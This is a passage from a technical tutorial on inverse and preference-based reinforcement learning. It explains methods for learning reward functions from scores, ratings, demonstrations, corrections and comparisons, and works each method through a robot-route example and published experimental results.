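A loop that always followed the best policy for the current fit could get stuck on (a, c), as in the example above. To avoid this, the program adds random noise to the fitted rewards before planning, with more noise in directions where the data leave them more uncertain. The noise sometimes makes b look better than a, so the robot tries it. Efroni and colleagues prove that the total regret over K rounds grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average regret per round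 shrinks towards zero. An alternative that adds a bonus for uncertainty has a stronger guarantee, but its planning step is computationally intractable.

A developer might expect to learn faster by asking for a score on each part of a trace. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, found that this depends on the form of the answer. If the user reports numerical totals, dividing each trace into m equal segments hardly changes the best achievable regret. If the user gives only a thumbs up or down, with a probability that follows the logistic rule, the regret bound contains the factor

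exp(H · r_max / 2m)

where H is the length of the trace and r_max is the largest reward per step. If H · r_max is 10, this factor is 148 for whole traces and 2.7 for five segments. Long traces have large totals, for which the logistic curve is almost flat, so nearly all the answers come out the same and reveal little.

Liu, Wang and colleagues extended both results to linear rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (October 2026). They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each trace, but equal segments had the best guarantee. The finding about numerical totals depends on the assumption that noise builds up with every step, so longer traces get noisier scores. When a person gives one overall number, the error may not grow with the length of the trace.

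### Ratings as classes

Least squares treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, but a person may not use the scale evenly. Rating-based methods treat the scores as ordered classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They usually replace the linear reward with a neural network.

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, rescale the predicted totals to run from 0 to 1 and divide this range into classes with boundaries B₀, B₁ and so on. If R is a trace's rescaled total, the model's probability that the user puts it in class i is proportional to

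exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where a higher k means a more consistent user. With five equal classes and k = 30, a trace in the exact middle of the range gets the middle rating with probability 62%. The program sets the boundaries so that each class contains as many traces as the user put there, then trains the network to make the user's ratings as likely as possible.

In a study with 20 participants and two rating classes, people gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. In the two tasks with a known reward, the agents did about as well with ratings as with comparisons, or better. White and colleagues warn that users may rate inconsistently as they tire, and that some classes may end up with very few traces.

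The formula also has a flaw. It pulls the predicted totals of all traces in a class towards the middle of that class, even if the user thinks some are much better than others. In January 2026, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, introduced a method without this problem, called R4. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick one trace at random from each rating class.
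2. Compute the total reward that the network predicts for each trace.
3. Rank the traces by these totals, with 0 for the lowest.
4. Take the mean squared difference between the ranks and the user's ratings, and adjust the network to reduce it.

Ordinary ranks change in jumps, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the network. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the predicted totals.

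Suppose the user gives a score of 0 to a run that never reaches the depot, 1 to the direct route and 2 to the dry route. With initial weights of −0.05 for mud and 1 for the depot, the runs total 0, 0.64 and 0.59, so their ranks are 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. With exact ranks, the loss is zero for any mud weight between about −0.43 and −0.08, so R4 recovers the order of the classes but not the distances between them.

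Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings and exact ranks, the rewards with zero loss are exactly those that put the classes in the right order. The earlier method can exclude the true reward. With noisy ratings, they show that R4's ranks tend towards each trace's average rating, so the order is still correct if better traces get higher ratings on average. They don't analyze how wrong labels affect which traces the program picks in step 1.

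On a simulated double pendulum, R4 and the earlier method did about equally well with error-free ratings. When 80% of its traces were randomly moved up or down by one class, R4 performed about as well as the earlier method did with 10% moved. The difference is large, but R4 should handle this kind of noise well. With four classes numbered 0 to 3 and errors kept within that scale, the average ratings at 80% noise would be 0.4, 1, 2 and 2.6, which are still in the right order. The test covers only one task and no errors larger than one class.

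R4 also did better than the earlier method with ratings from real people. Eight participants rated clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both. They could choose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 classes. Each reward was trained on 100 ratings from one person. For the hopping robot, agents trained with R4 earned an average of 1,410 under the task's built-in reward, compared with 724 for the earlier method.

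### Whether people add up rewards

All of these methods assume that a user's judgement reflects the total reward of a trace. As *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) explains, this means the person judges each step independently and adds up the results accurately. Psychological studies cited in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) found this unrealistic. People's ratings of an experience depend heavily on its most intense moments and its ending, a pattern known as the peak-end rule.

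Suppose a user scores a route by averaging its most intense reward and its last one. Both routes through the field end at the depot, which is worth 1, and no reward along the way is as intense, so both score 1. Least squares then gives the depot a weight of 1.69 and mud a weight of −0.14, which makes the two routes equally good. The fit is perfect, so the developer has no sign that the user minds mud more than the fitted weight suggests.

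El Asri and colleagues treat scores as noisy estimates of a trace's total reward. This accounts for random errors, but the peak-end rule biases a given trace's score in the same direction every time. Their dialogue experiment is some evidence that the method can tolerate scores that don't match the total, since its scores came from a model of real ratings rather than a sum of hidden rewards.

Burchfiel and colleagues reply that ordinary IRL makes a similar assumption, because it fails if the expert isn't maximising a sum of rewards. This is true, but a person could act to maximise that sum and still remember a trace by its peak and its ending, which would make their scores unreliable even though their demonstrations were reliable.

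R4 needs only the order of the ratings to be right, so it can handle a user who bunches most scores near the top of the scale. It can't help when the peak-end rule puts both routes in the same class, because it never compares traces within a class. In the R4 study, participants often gave different ratings to traces with similar built-in rewards. They may have cared about things the built-in reward leaves out, rated inconsistently, or not added up rewards. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

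One partial remedy is to change how people watch the traces. In the 2021 paper on tree-structured rewards, the videos played in a loop with no time limit so participants could review every part. The 2022 paper instead drops the assumption and learns a reward that can depend on what happened earlier in the trace. Such a reward can reproduce the user's ratings more closely, but a policy trained on it may learn to produce memorable endings. That might suit a holiday planner, which is the paper's example, but not a robot whose user wants less mud on every part of the route.

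A developer can test for the problem by having some users score the same traces twice. If the fitted reward's errors are much larger than the differences between the two sets of scores, the sum is a poor model of how these users judge, or an important feature is missing. The test works only with many more traces than weights, since otherwise the regression can fit almost any scores.

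## Updating the reward from demonstrated and corrected traces

A score measures one trace, while a demonstration or correction gives the program a better trace to compare with the learner's own. The comparison uses feature totals. For example, if the user's route contains less mud than the robot's, the weight for mud should probably fall. Most of the methods below use this difference, but they make different assumptions about the user's trace. Some are designed to match it, while others only require it to be a little better than the robot's.

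### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

In Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, an expert demonstrates the task before the loop starts. The program averages the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations to estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. It then runs this loop without further help from the expert:

```
1. choose any policy and compute its feature expectations μ₀
2. find weights w that favour the expert over the policies so far,
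   and the gap t that remains between them
3. if t ≤ ε, stop
4. compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ
5. compute and store its feature expectations, then go back to line 2
```

Line 2 has two versions. The max-margin version looks for the weights under which the expert beats every stored policy by as much as possible:

maximise t over w and t, subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every stored policy j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

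Without the limit on the length of w, doubling w would double the margin. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, solves the same problem, so existing software can find w.

The projection version needs no solver. It keeps a single point μ̄, which starts at μ₀. When the program has computed a new policy with feature expectations μ, it applies

μ̄ ← μ̄ + [(μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / (μ − μ̄)·(μ − μ̄)] (μ − μ̄)

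and then sets w = μ_E − μ̄ and t = ‖μ_E − μ̄‖. The first formula moves μ̄ to the point nearest the expert on the line through μ̄ and μ. The new weights point from there towards the expert. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, this version converged slightly faster than max-margin.

### Two projection rounds in the field

Suppose the expert takes the dry route, so μ_E = (0, 0.59), where the first entry is for mud and the second is for the depot. The robot's first policy is the direct route, so μ̄ = (1.71, 0.73).

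In round 1, the weights are w = (0 − 1.71, 0.59 − 0.73) = (−1.71, −0.14), and the distance to the expert is 1.72. Both weights are negative, so the best policy avoids both the depot and the mud. The robot stays on plain ground forever, which gives μ = (0, 0).

In round 2, the fraction in the formula is 3.03 / 3.46 = 0.88, so μ̄ moves 88% of the way from (1.71, 0.73) to (0, 0), reaching (0.21, 0.09). The new weights are w = (−0.21, 0.50), and the distance falls to 0.54. Under these weights, the dry route is worth 0.30, while the direct route and wandering are both worth 0. The robot therefore takes the dry route, which matches the expert exactly, and the loop ends at the next check.

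The first round wrongly gave the depot a negative weight because the expert arrives there later than the direct route does. The second round corrected the sign because wandering never reaches the depot.

The final weights make mud −0.43 times as valuable as the depot, but the hidden ratio is −0.3. The regret is still zero. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee explains why the weights don't have to be right:

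|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's for every hidden reward whose weights have length at most 1. This bound doesn't involve the learned weights, which the algorithm uses only to find the next policy.

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows the same thing. One of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the program ran 30 rounds per style. In the "nice" style, the driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, but the learned weights for the two lanes were almost identical (0.0078 and 0.0077). In the "nasty" style, the driver's only aim was to hit other cars. The program learned a positive reward for collisions, but also a clear penalty for leaving the road on the left. The learned policies still looked like the demonstrations in all five styles.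 Nobody had specified a true reward, so the regret is unknown.

Two minutes of driving is very little data. With two features and γ = 0.9, the paper's worst-case formula would require about 175,000 demonstrations to come within 0.1 of the expert's value with 95% probability. But in the grid experiments, a few traces were enough to get close to the expert's performance. A simple imitator that repeated the expert's action in states it had seen and acted randomly elsewhere needed far more traces.

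### The mixture of policies

When the loop stops, the program has a list of policies. At least one comes within ε of the expert under the hidden reward, but identifying it requires w*, which the program doesn't have. The developer can inspect the policies and pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did for the driving styles.

The alternative is to mix the policies. The program finds probabilities λ that bring the weighted average Σ λᵢμᵢ as close as possible to μ_E. At the start of each run, the robot draws one policy using these probabilities and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations equal this weighted average, so the mixture is within ε of the expert. With k features, the mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies.

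The robot matches the expert's feature totals only on average. Suppose a third route crosses one muddy cell, on its second step, and reaches the depot on the fourth. Its feature totals are 0.81 and 0.66. A robot that takes the direct route in 47% of runs and the dry route in the rest has the same feature expectations. An expert who demonstrated the third route could end up with a robot that never takes it and crosses two muddy cells in almost half of its runs. If the hidden reward is linear in these features, this mixture earns the same expected reward as the third route. If the expert minds the second muddy cell more than the first, because that is where the wheels get stuck, the mixture is worse, and the algorithm cannot detect this.

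### Multiplicative weights: doing better than the expert

Matching feature expectations also copies an expert's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) points out that Abbeel and Ng's policy performs close to the expert's level, even when the expert performs badly.

Their remedy uses something that developers often know, which is whether more of a feature is good or bad. They write every feature so that more is better (for example, −1 for a muddy cell), which lets them assume that no weight is negative. They also scale the weights to add up to 1. The program then looks for the mixture ψ that beats the expert by the most under the least favourable weights:

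maximise over ψ: min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

This is a two-player game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the reward. The program solves it over T rounds. In each round it computes an optimal policy for the current weights, then updates the weight of every feature i:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ · β^Gᵢ, where Gᵢ = [(1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2] / 4 and β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T))

Because β is less than 1, features on which the policy outperforms the expert lose the most weight. Rescaling then shifts weight to the features on which the policy does worse than the expert. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of all T policies.

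Suppose a poor demonstrator crosses both muddy cells and then dawdles, reaching the depot on the fifth step. The direct route is faster but equally muddy, and the dry route is just as slow but has no mud. The game's solution takes the direct route in 93% of runs and the dry route in 7%. Under the hidden reward, this mixture is worth 0.24, compared with 0.08 for the demonstrator and 0.59 for the dry route alone. The mixture misses most of the possible gain because it is chosen to be safe against every possible pair of weights, including those that put almost nothing on mud.

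Syed and Schapire compared their method with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator. The three features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrated driving | Projection | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 1.1 collisions | Fast, 0.5 collisions |
| Slow, aims for cars and grass | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second | Same as demonstrator | Medium speed, no collisions, never off-road |
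| None | – | – | Medium speed, no collisions, never off-road |

With the worst demonstrator, the method produced the same driving as with no demonstrator. The improvement therefore came from the feature signs, which the developer supplied. When a feature's sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including the feature twice, once with each sign. Doing this for every feature removes the advantage, and the method goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

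### Maximum entropy: allowing for an imperfect expert

A real demonstrator doesn't take the same route every time. If someone takes the dry route in nine runs and the direct route in one, no useful reward makes both exactly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues addressed this with a probabilistic model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). It also settles an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's approach, where many different mixtures of policies can match the same feature expectations. Of all the probability distributions over traces that match the expert's feature totals, the method selects the one with the highest entropy, which builds in no other preference. If f is a trace's feature totals and actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

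P(trace) ∝ exp(w·f)

Traces with equal reward are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. With only two possible traces, this is the logistic choice rule with β = 1. The program chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. As Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey show in an extended abstract with the same title, the gradient is just a difference of feature expectations, so each update is

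w ← w + η(μ_E − E_w[f])

where η is a step size and E_w[f] is the average under the current weights.

Suppose the direct and dry routes are the only options, and the initial weights are −0.05 for mud and 1 for the depot. The model predicts the dry route in 49% of runs. Its predicted mud total averages 0.88, while the expert's averages 0.17, so with η = 1 the mud weight falls by 0.71 to −0.76. The depot weight falls to 0.94. The model now predicts the dry route in 76% of runs, and further updates bring this up to the observed 90%. If the expert had taken the dry route every time, the weights would have kept growing in magnitude, because the model would predict that route 100% of the time only with infinite weights. To prevent this, an implementation needs a penalty on large weights or a limit on the number of updates.

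Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of location data from Pittsburgh taxi drivers and used the learned reward to recommend routes. Most of the computation goes into E_w[f], an average over every possible trace. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that computing this average exactly produced better rewards than approximating it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy, a variant that also handles actions with random outcomes, as the most popular form of IRL.

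### Coactive learning: slightly better is enough

In all the methods so far, the demonstrations arrive before the loop starts. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, put the user inside it. The robot proposes a trace y, and the user either accepts it or returns an improved trace ȳ. The program then adds the difference between their feature totals to the weights:

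w ← w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

The improved trace does not have to be optimal or even good. Jain and colleagues measure the quality of a correction by α, the fraction of the shown trace's regret that it removes on average. Their bound on the average regret shrinks with more rounds, but more slowly when α is small. The bound includes a separate term for corrections that remove less than this fraction.

In the field, the robot starts with a mud weight of −0.05 and a depot weight of 1, and shows the direct route. The user doesn't think of the dry route, but points out the route with one muddy cell, which removes 53% of the regret. The mud weight becomes −0.05 + (0.81 − 1.71) = −0.95, and the depot weight becomes 1 + (0.66 − 0.73) = 0.93. The robot now takes the dry route, which is better than the one the user suggested.

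The depot weight fell because the corrected route arrives one step later, though the user had no complaint about the depot. The update can't separate the change the user wanted from its side effects. Here the side effect is harmless, and a later correction in the other direction could undo it. But because of such side effects, a developer shouldn't interpret individual weights after only a few corrections.

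Jain and colleagues tested coactive learning on Baxter, a two-armed robot that moved groceries through a checkout. Users could click on a better trace in a ranked list, or take hold of the arm and move one point of its path. An expert had rated 1,300 traces, and the researchers used these ratings only to measure how well each method ranked traces, with 1 as a perfect score. Averaged over the first 20 rounds, coactive learning scored 0.89 and a planner with hand-coded preferences scored 0.57. A max-margin method that treated every correction as optimal scored 0.45, because it accumulated examples that contradicted one another. Feeding corrections into an algorithm designed for expert demonstrations carries the same risk.

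Five people then trained the robot on ten tasks. They needed about three clicks and two arm movements per task, which took 5.5 minutes on average, and gave their own results a mean rating of 3.8 out of 5. They relied more on moving the arm as tasks got harder. Moving the arm also helps when every trace in the list is bad, because a click can only choose among those traces. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) added 35 household tasks on a second robot, and the max-margin method again did much worse.

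### Interactive System Optimizer

Few studies run IRL repeatedly with simulated users while something else in the loop changes. One that does is Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems*. Their algorithm, Interactive System Optimizer (ISO), is for systems such as search engines. The user is the agent, the pages are the states, and the developer controls the transition probabilities, which determine the page that follows each click. Each round works as follows:

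1. Record traces of users working with the current system.
2. Infer the users' reward from the traces with maximum entropy IRL.
3. Compute the users' best policy for that reward.
4. Swap the roles. The system becomes the agent, its actions are the choice of next page, and the users' policy supplies the transitions.
5. Compute the system's best policy, which becomes the new transition probabilities. Users then adapt to the new system.

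Users give no explicit feedback. The program assumes that their behaviour is approximately rational and that they all want the same thing.

The simulations used 64 states and 4 actions, with a hidden reward of 1 in a quarter of the states and 0 elsewhere. In each round the program received 15,000 traces of 30 to 40 steps. In some tests, the simulated users behaved optimally. In others, 20% or 60% of the traces came from an adversarial user who chose the actions an optimal user would be least likely to take. In a third group of tests, users failed to choose the best action 20% or 60% of the time. The table shows the average value to users, measured by the hidden reward, before and after about 100 rounds across 40 random systems. The figures come from the revised paper, *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (2020).

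| Possible next states per action | Before | Optimal users | 60% adversarial traces | 60% wrong actions | Exact scores instead of IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.86 | 3.71 | 3.72 | 4.08 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.04 | 3.41 | 3.83 | 4.21 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 1.92 | 1.96 | 4.21 |

The paper lists the change from 1.50 to 4.21 as an improvement of 281%, but the increase is 181%. The 281% figure is the final value divided by the initial one.

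ISO improved the system under every condition, even when most of the traces were adversarial. The weak results are in the last row, where even optimal users gave the program too little information. Li, Kiseleva and colleagues found that the traces became more alike as the system improved, because most passed through the same states, and that the inferred reward got worse from round to round. This is another form of the problem of showing only the best policy's traces. With 32 next states, making 20% of the traces adversarial gave a final value of 2.52, slightly above the 2.45 for purely optimal users. The difference could be chance, or the extra variety may have helped.

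The revised paper adds a version with neural networks, continuous states and an adversarial form of IRL. This version also improved the system over three rounds, but the gains were smaller when the hidden reward was a random network, and in some settings the first round made the system worse. No real users took part in either version.

### ITERS: marking what is wrong

A user who can't supply a better trace may still be able to mark the bad part of one. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, built a loop around this kind of feedback, called ITERS. It starts with a reward that the developer has written and that may be missing something. In each round the program trains the agent for 10,000 or 20,000 steps and shows the user its ten best traces under the current reward. The user marks unwanted stretches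 and explains each mark in one of three ways:

- by naming the feature that matters, such as the car's position across the road;
- by naming the actions that matter, such as four turns in a row;
- by writing a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".

The explanation lets the program turn one mark into 10,000 training examples. It keeps the important parts of the marked stretch and randomises everything else. A neural network R_s then learns to predict how many times the user has marked a given stretch, and the agent trains on

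reward = R_env − λ R_s(last few steps)

where R_env is the developer's reward. The paper's own equation has a plus sign, but it describes the term as a penalty and the network predicts positive counts, so the code has to subtract it. There is another detail to watch. The penalty depends on the last few steps, so it is not a reward function of the MDP unless the state includes those steps.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS with a simulated user on three tasks, each with one term missing from the reward. In the first, the agent received a penalty of 1 for stepping forward and none for turning on the spot, so it turned forever and never reached its goal.

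| Task | Missing from the reward | Rounds | Best λ | Marked stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | Cost of turning | 50 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Motorway driving | Cost of changing lanes | 50 | 2 | 123.33 |
| Stock control | Cost of deliveries | 30 | 0.5 | 4.34 |

With the best λ, the agents on the grid and in stock control performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The driving agent changed lanes about as rarely as one trained on the true reward. Results depended heavily on λ. The smallest values failed to correct the behaviour in time, and the grid agent learned more slowly with a value of 0.2 than with 0.1, perhaps because the penalty also discouraged good actions. The researchers chose λ by hand and averaged each result over three random seeds.

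The user does more work than the small number of marks suggests. At ten traces a round, someone would have to look through up to 500 traces on the grid to make three marks. The simulated user also gave perfect explanations. In the stock control task, its rule was almost a definition of the missing term, and a person who could write that rule could probably have added the term to the reward directly. ITERS would be more useful if it also worked with vague or partly wrong explanations, but Gajcin and colleagues didn't test this.

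### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

The methods so far return one reward or one mixture of policies. In May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, took a different approach, which keeps every reward consistent with the data. For each demonstrator k, the developer declares an upper limit εₖ on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best. A reward stays in the feasible set if it satisfies

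max over π′ of w·μ(π′) − w·μ(πₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

The left side is the demonstrator's regret under the weights w. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink. Earlier work showed that imperfect demonstrators help narrow the set, but assumed that an optimal one was also available. Kim and colleagues need neither an optimal demonstrator nor a formula for how demonstrators make mistakes, such as the exponential one in maximum entropy IRL.

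The field shows how this can work. Fix the depot weight at 1 and suppose that mud is never good.

- Ana takes the direct route, and the developer declares that she loses at most 0.4. This rules out any mud weight below −0.31.
- Ben takes the dry route but wastes a step, and the developer declares a loss of at most 0.06. This rules out any mud weight above −0.08.

The hidden weight of −0.3 lies in the remaining range. The dry route is optimal for nearly every weight in that range, though neither Ana nor Ben demonstrated this route.

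The method now depends on the declared limits instead of an optimal demonstrator. If the developer had declared 0.3 for Ana, the set would have ended at −0.26 and excluded the hidden reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. With a simulated user, the developer can compute the exact limits from the hidden reward, so an experiment should also test what happens when the declared limits are wrong.

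The feasible set can still contain useless rewards, such as a constant reward. The program therefore picks the reward in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a poor baseline policy, such as random actions. Linear programming can find this reward in a small MDP.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible value under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, the gap barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and nearly all of them ignored nearly every portal.

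They also trained a reward on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using five simulated demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned reward scored a fully correct answer higher than one with a mistake in 75% of cases, up from 64% with one demonstrator. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

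## Updating the reward from comparisons and written feedback

A comparison gives the program less information than a score or a correction, because it doesn't show how much better one trace is or what would be better than both. Most methods learn a reward from comparisons by looking for the weights that make the user's choices likely.

### The comparison likelihood

Suppose the user prefers trace A to trace B, and let x = μ(A) − μ(B) be the difference between their discounted feature totals. Under the logistic choice rule, the weights w give this answer the probability

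p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·x))

If the user's errors are independent, the probability of all the answers is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L(w) = Σ log pᵢ

The slope of log p with respect to β w·x is 1 − p. The gradient of L is therefore β Σ (1 − pᵢ) xᵢ, and one step of size η uphill is

w ← w + ηβ Σ (1 − pᵢ) xᵢ

Each answer moves the weights towards the features of the better trace, as in coactive learning. The factor 1 − p keeps the move small unless the current weights gave the answer a low probability.

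Suppose the learner in the field example starts with weights of −0.05 for mud and 1 for the depot, and the user prefers the dry route to the direct one. Then x = (0 − 1.71, 0.59 − 0.73) = (−1.71, −0.14). Under the current weights, the dry route is worth 0.05 less than the direct one, so with β = 6 the predicted probability of the user's answer is 42%. With η = 0.05, the program adds 0.05 × 6 × 0.58 × x, or about 0.17x, to the weights. The mud weight falls to −0.35 and the depot weight to 0.98. The robot now takes the dry route, and the predicted probability of the same answer rises to 94%. If the user repeated the answer, the mud weight would fall by only another 0.03.

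L is concave, so small enough steps never get stuck at a lower peak. But if the user prefers the dry route every time, the weights keep growing unless the program penalises their size, as in maximum entropy IRL.

Errors solve this problem because their frequency indicates how strong the preference is. If the user prefers the dry route in nine answers out of ten, the best fit is p = 0.9. With the depot weight fixed at 1, this gives a mud weight of −0.30. But a single pair gives only one equation, and a mud weight of −0.38 with a depot weight of 2 fits equally well, so the program needs other pairs to find both weights.

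### What a posterior adds

A single best estimate doesn't show how many other weights fit almost as well. A Bayesian program instead keeps a probability for every candidate and updates it after each answer:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) · p₁(w) · p₂(w) · …

Suppose the depot weight is 1 and four mud weights are equally likely at the start. The user prefers the dry route to the direct one and gives the same answer when asked again.

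| Mud weight | Probability of this answer | Posterior after one answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| −0.1 | 55% | 20% | 14% |
| −0.3 | 90% | 33% | 37% |
| −0.6 | 99.5% | 36% | 45% |

The single best estimate is −0.6, because a stronger dislike of mud always makes this answer more likely, but −0.3 is nearly as plausible in the posterior. After one answer, the dry route has an 89% probability of being the better of the two, which may be enough to stop asking. On the flooded field, where the dry route takes ten cells, the probability is only 69%. The best estimate of −0.6 favours the dry route on both fields but does not show that the second choice is much less certain.

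When the reward is linear in its weights, uncertainty about those weights doesn't make planning harder, because the policy that is optimal for the average weights also has the highest expected value.

### Programming by Feedback

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour and colleagues built the whole loop around a posterior:

1. Search for a policy that is likely to improve on the best trace so far, given the current posterior.
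2. Run the policy and show the user one trace.
3. Ask whether this trace is better than the best one so far.
4. Update the posterior, and repeat until the user stops.

As in *APRIL*, the user has to remember the best earlier trace. The prior is uniform over weight vectors of length 1.

The posterior allows for limited competence through the ridge model, in which the user errs only if two traces differ by less than δ. The program doesn't know δ and assumes that each answer has a new value, drawn uniformly between 0 and M. Let z be the value of A minus the value of B under the candidate weights, and suppose it is positive. With probability z/M, δ is below z and the user is certain to choose A. Otherwise the ridge formula applies. Averaging over δ gives

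P(A over B | w) = 1/2 + (z / 2M) · (1 + log(M / |z|))

The same formula holds for negative z, and the program caps z at M and −M. Multiplying these terms for all the answers gives the posterior without numerical integration over δ. Akrour and colleagues let δ vary because, with a fixed value, a single unusually large mistake could prevent the program from identifying the reward of an otherwise consistent user.

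The table shows roughly how many comparisons the program needed.

| Task | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 |
| Nao humanoid robot reaching a pose, 13 states | 10 |
| Riding a bicycle | 15 |
| Nao robot, 20 states | 24 |
| Grid with 25 states | 30 |

An earlier preference-based method needed about 15 queries for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. The small grid took the most comparisons because its features recorded only the time spent in each state, so learning about one cell did not help with its neighbours. The pole task had nine features, each describing a region of angles and speeds. The number of comparisons therefore depends heavily on the features, and the reward can be easy to learn even when the control problem is hard.

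### Why assuming a poor user causes mistakes

Akrour and colleagues used the grid to vary the simulated user's true limit, M_E, separately from the limit the program assumed, M_A. Each took the values 0.25, 0.5 and 1, where a higher number means a less competent user. They averaged the results over 21 runs.

The quality of the learned policy depended mainly on the user's true competence. But whatever that competence was, the user made more mistakes when the program assumed a less competent user, even though the code that generates the user's errors doesn't use this assumption.

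This happens because the assumed M_A changes which traces the program shows the user. Suppose the user prefers the dry route to the direct one, and the candidate mud weights are −0.3 and 0. The answer favours −0.3 by about 17 to 1 with M_A = 0.25, but by only 3 to 1 with M_A = 1. A program that assumes a more error-prone user therefore learns less from each answer and keeps showing poor traces for longer. Poor traces tend to be close in value, and the ridge model makes mistakes only on close pairs, so its mistakes slow the learning further. With M_A = 0.25, the program soon shows better traces, which are easier to compare.

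This mechanism requires the teacher's error rate to depend on the gap in value, but the Mistake teacher would make the same share of mistakes whatever the program showed it.

The experiment also doesn't support assuming a perfect user, because M_A was never smaller than M_E. If M_A is too small, the formula gives some answers a probability of zero. With M_A = 0.25, one mistaken choice of the direct route would permanently rule out the hidden mud weight of −0.3. It is safer to set M_A slightly above the user's real limit. Akrour and colleagues likewise conclude on their poster for the paper that the computer should place only limited trust in the user.

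### Interactive value iteration

An exact planner can often find the best action even when some rewards are unknown. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini (2013) use this to avoid asking the user unnecessary questions. They assume the user can rank the possible rewards, r₁ < r₂ < … < r_k, but can't give their numerical values.

The algorithm runs value iteration with lists in place of single values. Each list holds the discounted number of times that the robot expects to receive each reward. To choose between two lists v and v′, the algorithm works as follows:

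1. For every reward level, add up the entries at that level and above. If v has at least as high a total as v′ at every level, v is better whatever the numbers are.
2. Otherwise, use linear programming to find the smallest possible value of (v − v′)·r, given the answers so far. If it isn't negative, v is better. Run the same test for v′.
3. If neither test settles the matter, ask the user which list is better, and add the answer as a constraint on r.

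Suppose the field has three rewards, for mud, plain ground and the depot. The algorithm fixes the lowest at 0 and the highest at 1, so only the reward for plain ground is unknown. This rescaling is safe only if all runs are equally long, so we assume the robot stays on plain ground forever after reaching the depot.

| Route | Mud | Plain ground | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.71 | 7.56 | 0.73 |
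| One muddy cell | 0.81 | 8.53 | 0.66 |
| Dry | 0 | 9.41 | 0.59 |
| Dry with a wasted step | 0 | 9.47 | 0.53 |

The dry route beats the version with a wasted step in the first test, so the algorithm never queries the user about that pair. The choice between the direct and dry routes depends on whether plain ground is worth more than 0.075, so the algorithm has to query the user. If the user prefers the dry route, the new constraint also places it above the route with one muddy cell, so one query is enough to rank the dry route above all three alternatives.

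Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (2015) then cut the number of questions by more than half. It tested its changes on allocating servers and on prompting a person with dementia through a daily task such as handwashing.

| Version | Servers | Daily task |
|---|---|---|
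| Original | 189 | 170 |
| Computes all actions before asking | 109 | 115 |
| Also asks the most informative question first | 87 | 78 |
| Also tolerates small errors in early sweeps | 66 | 71 |

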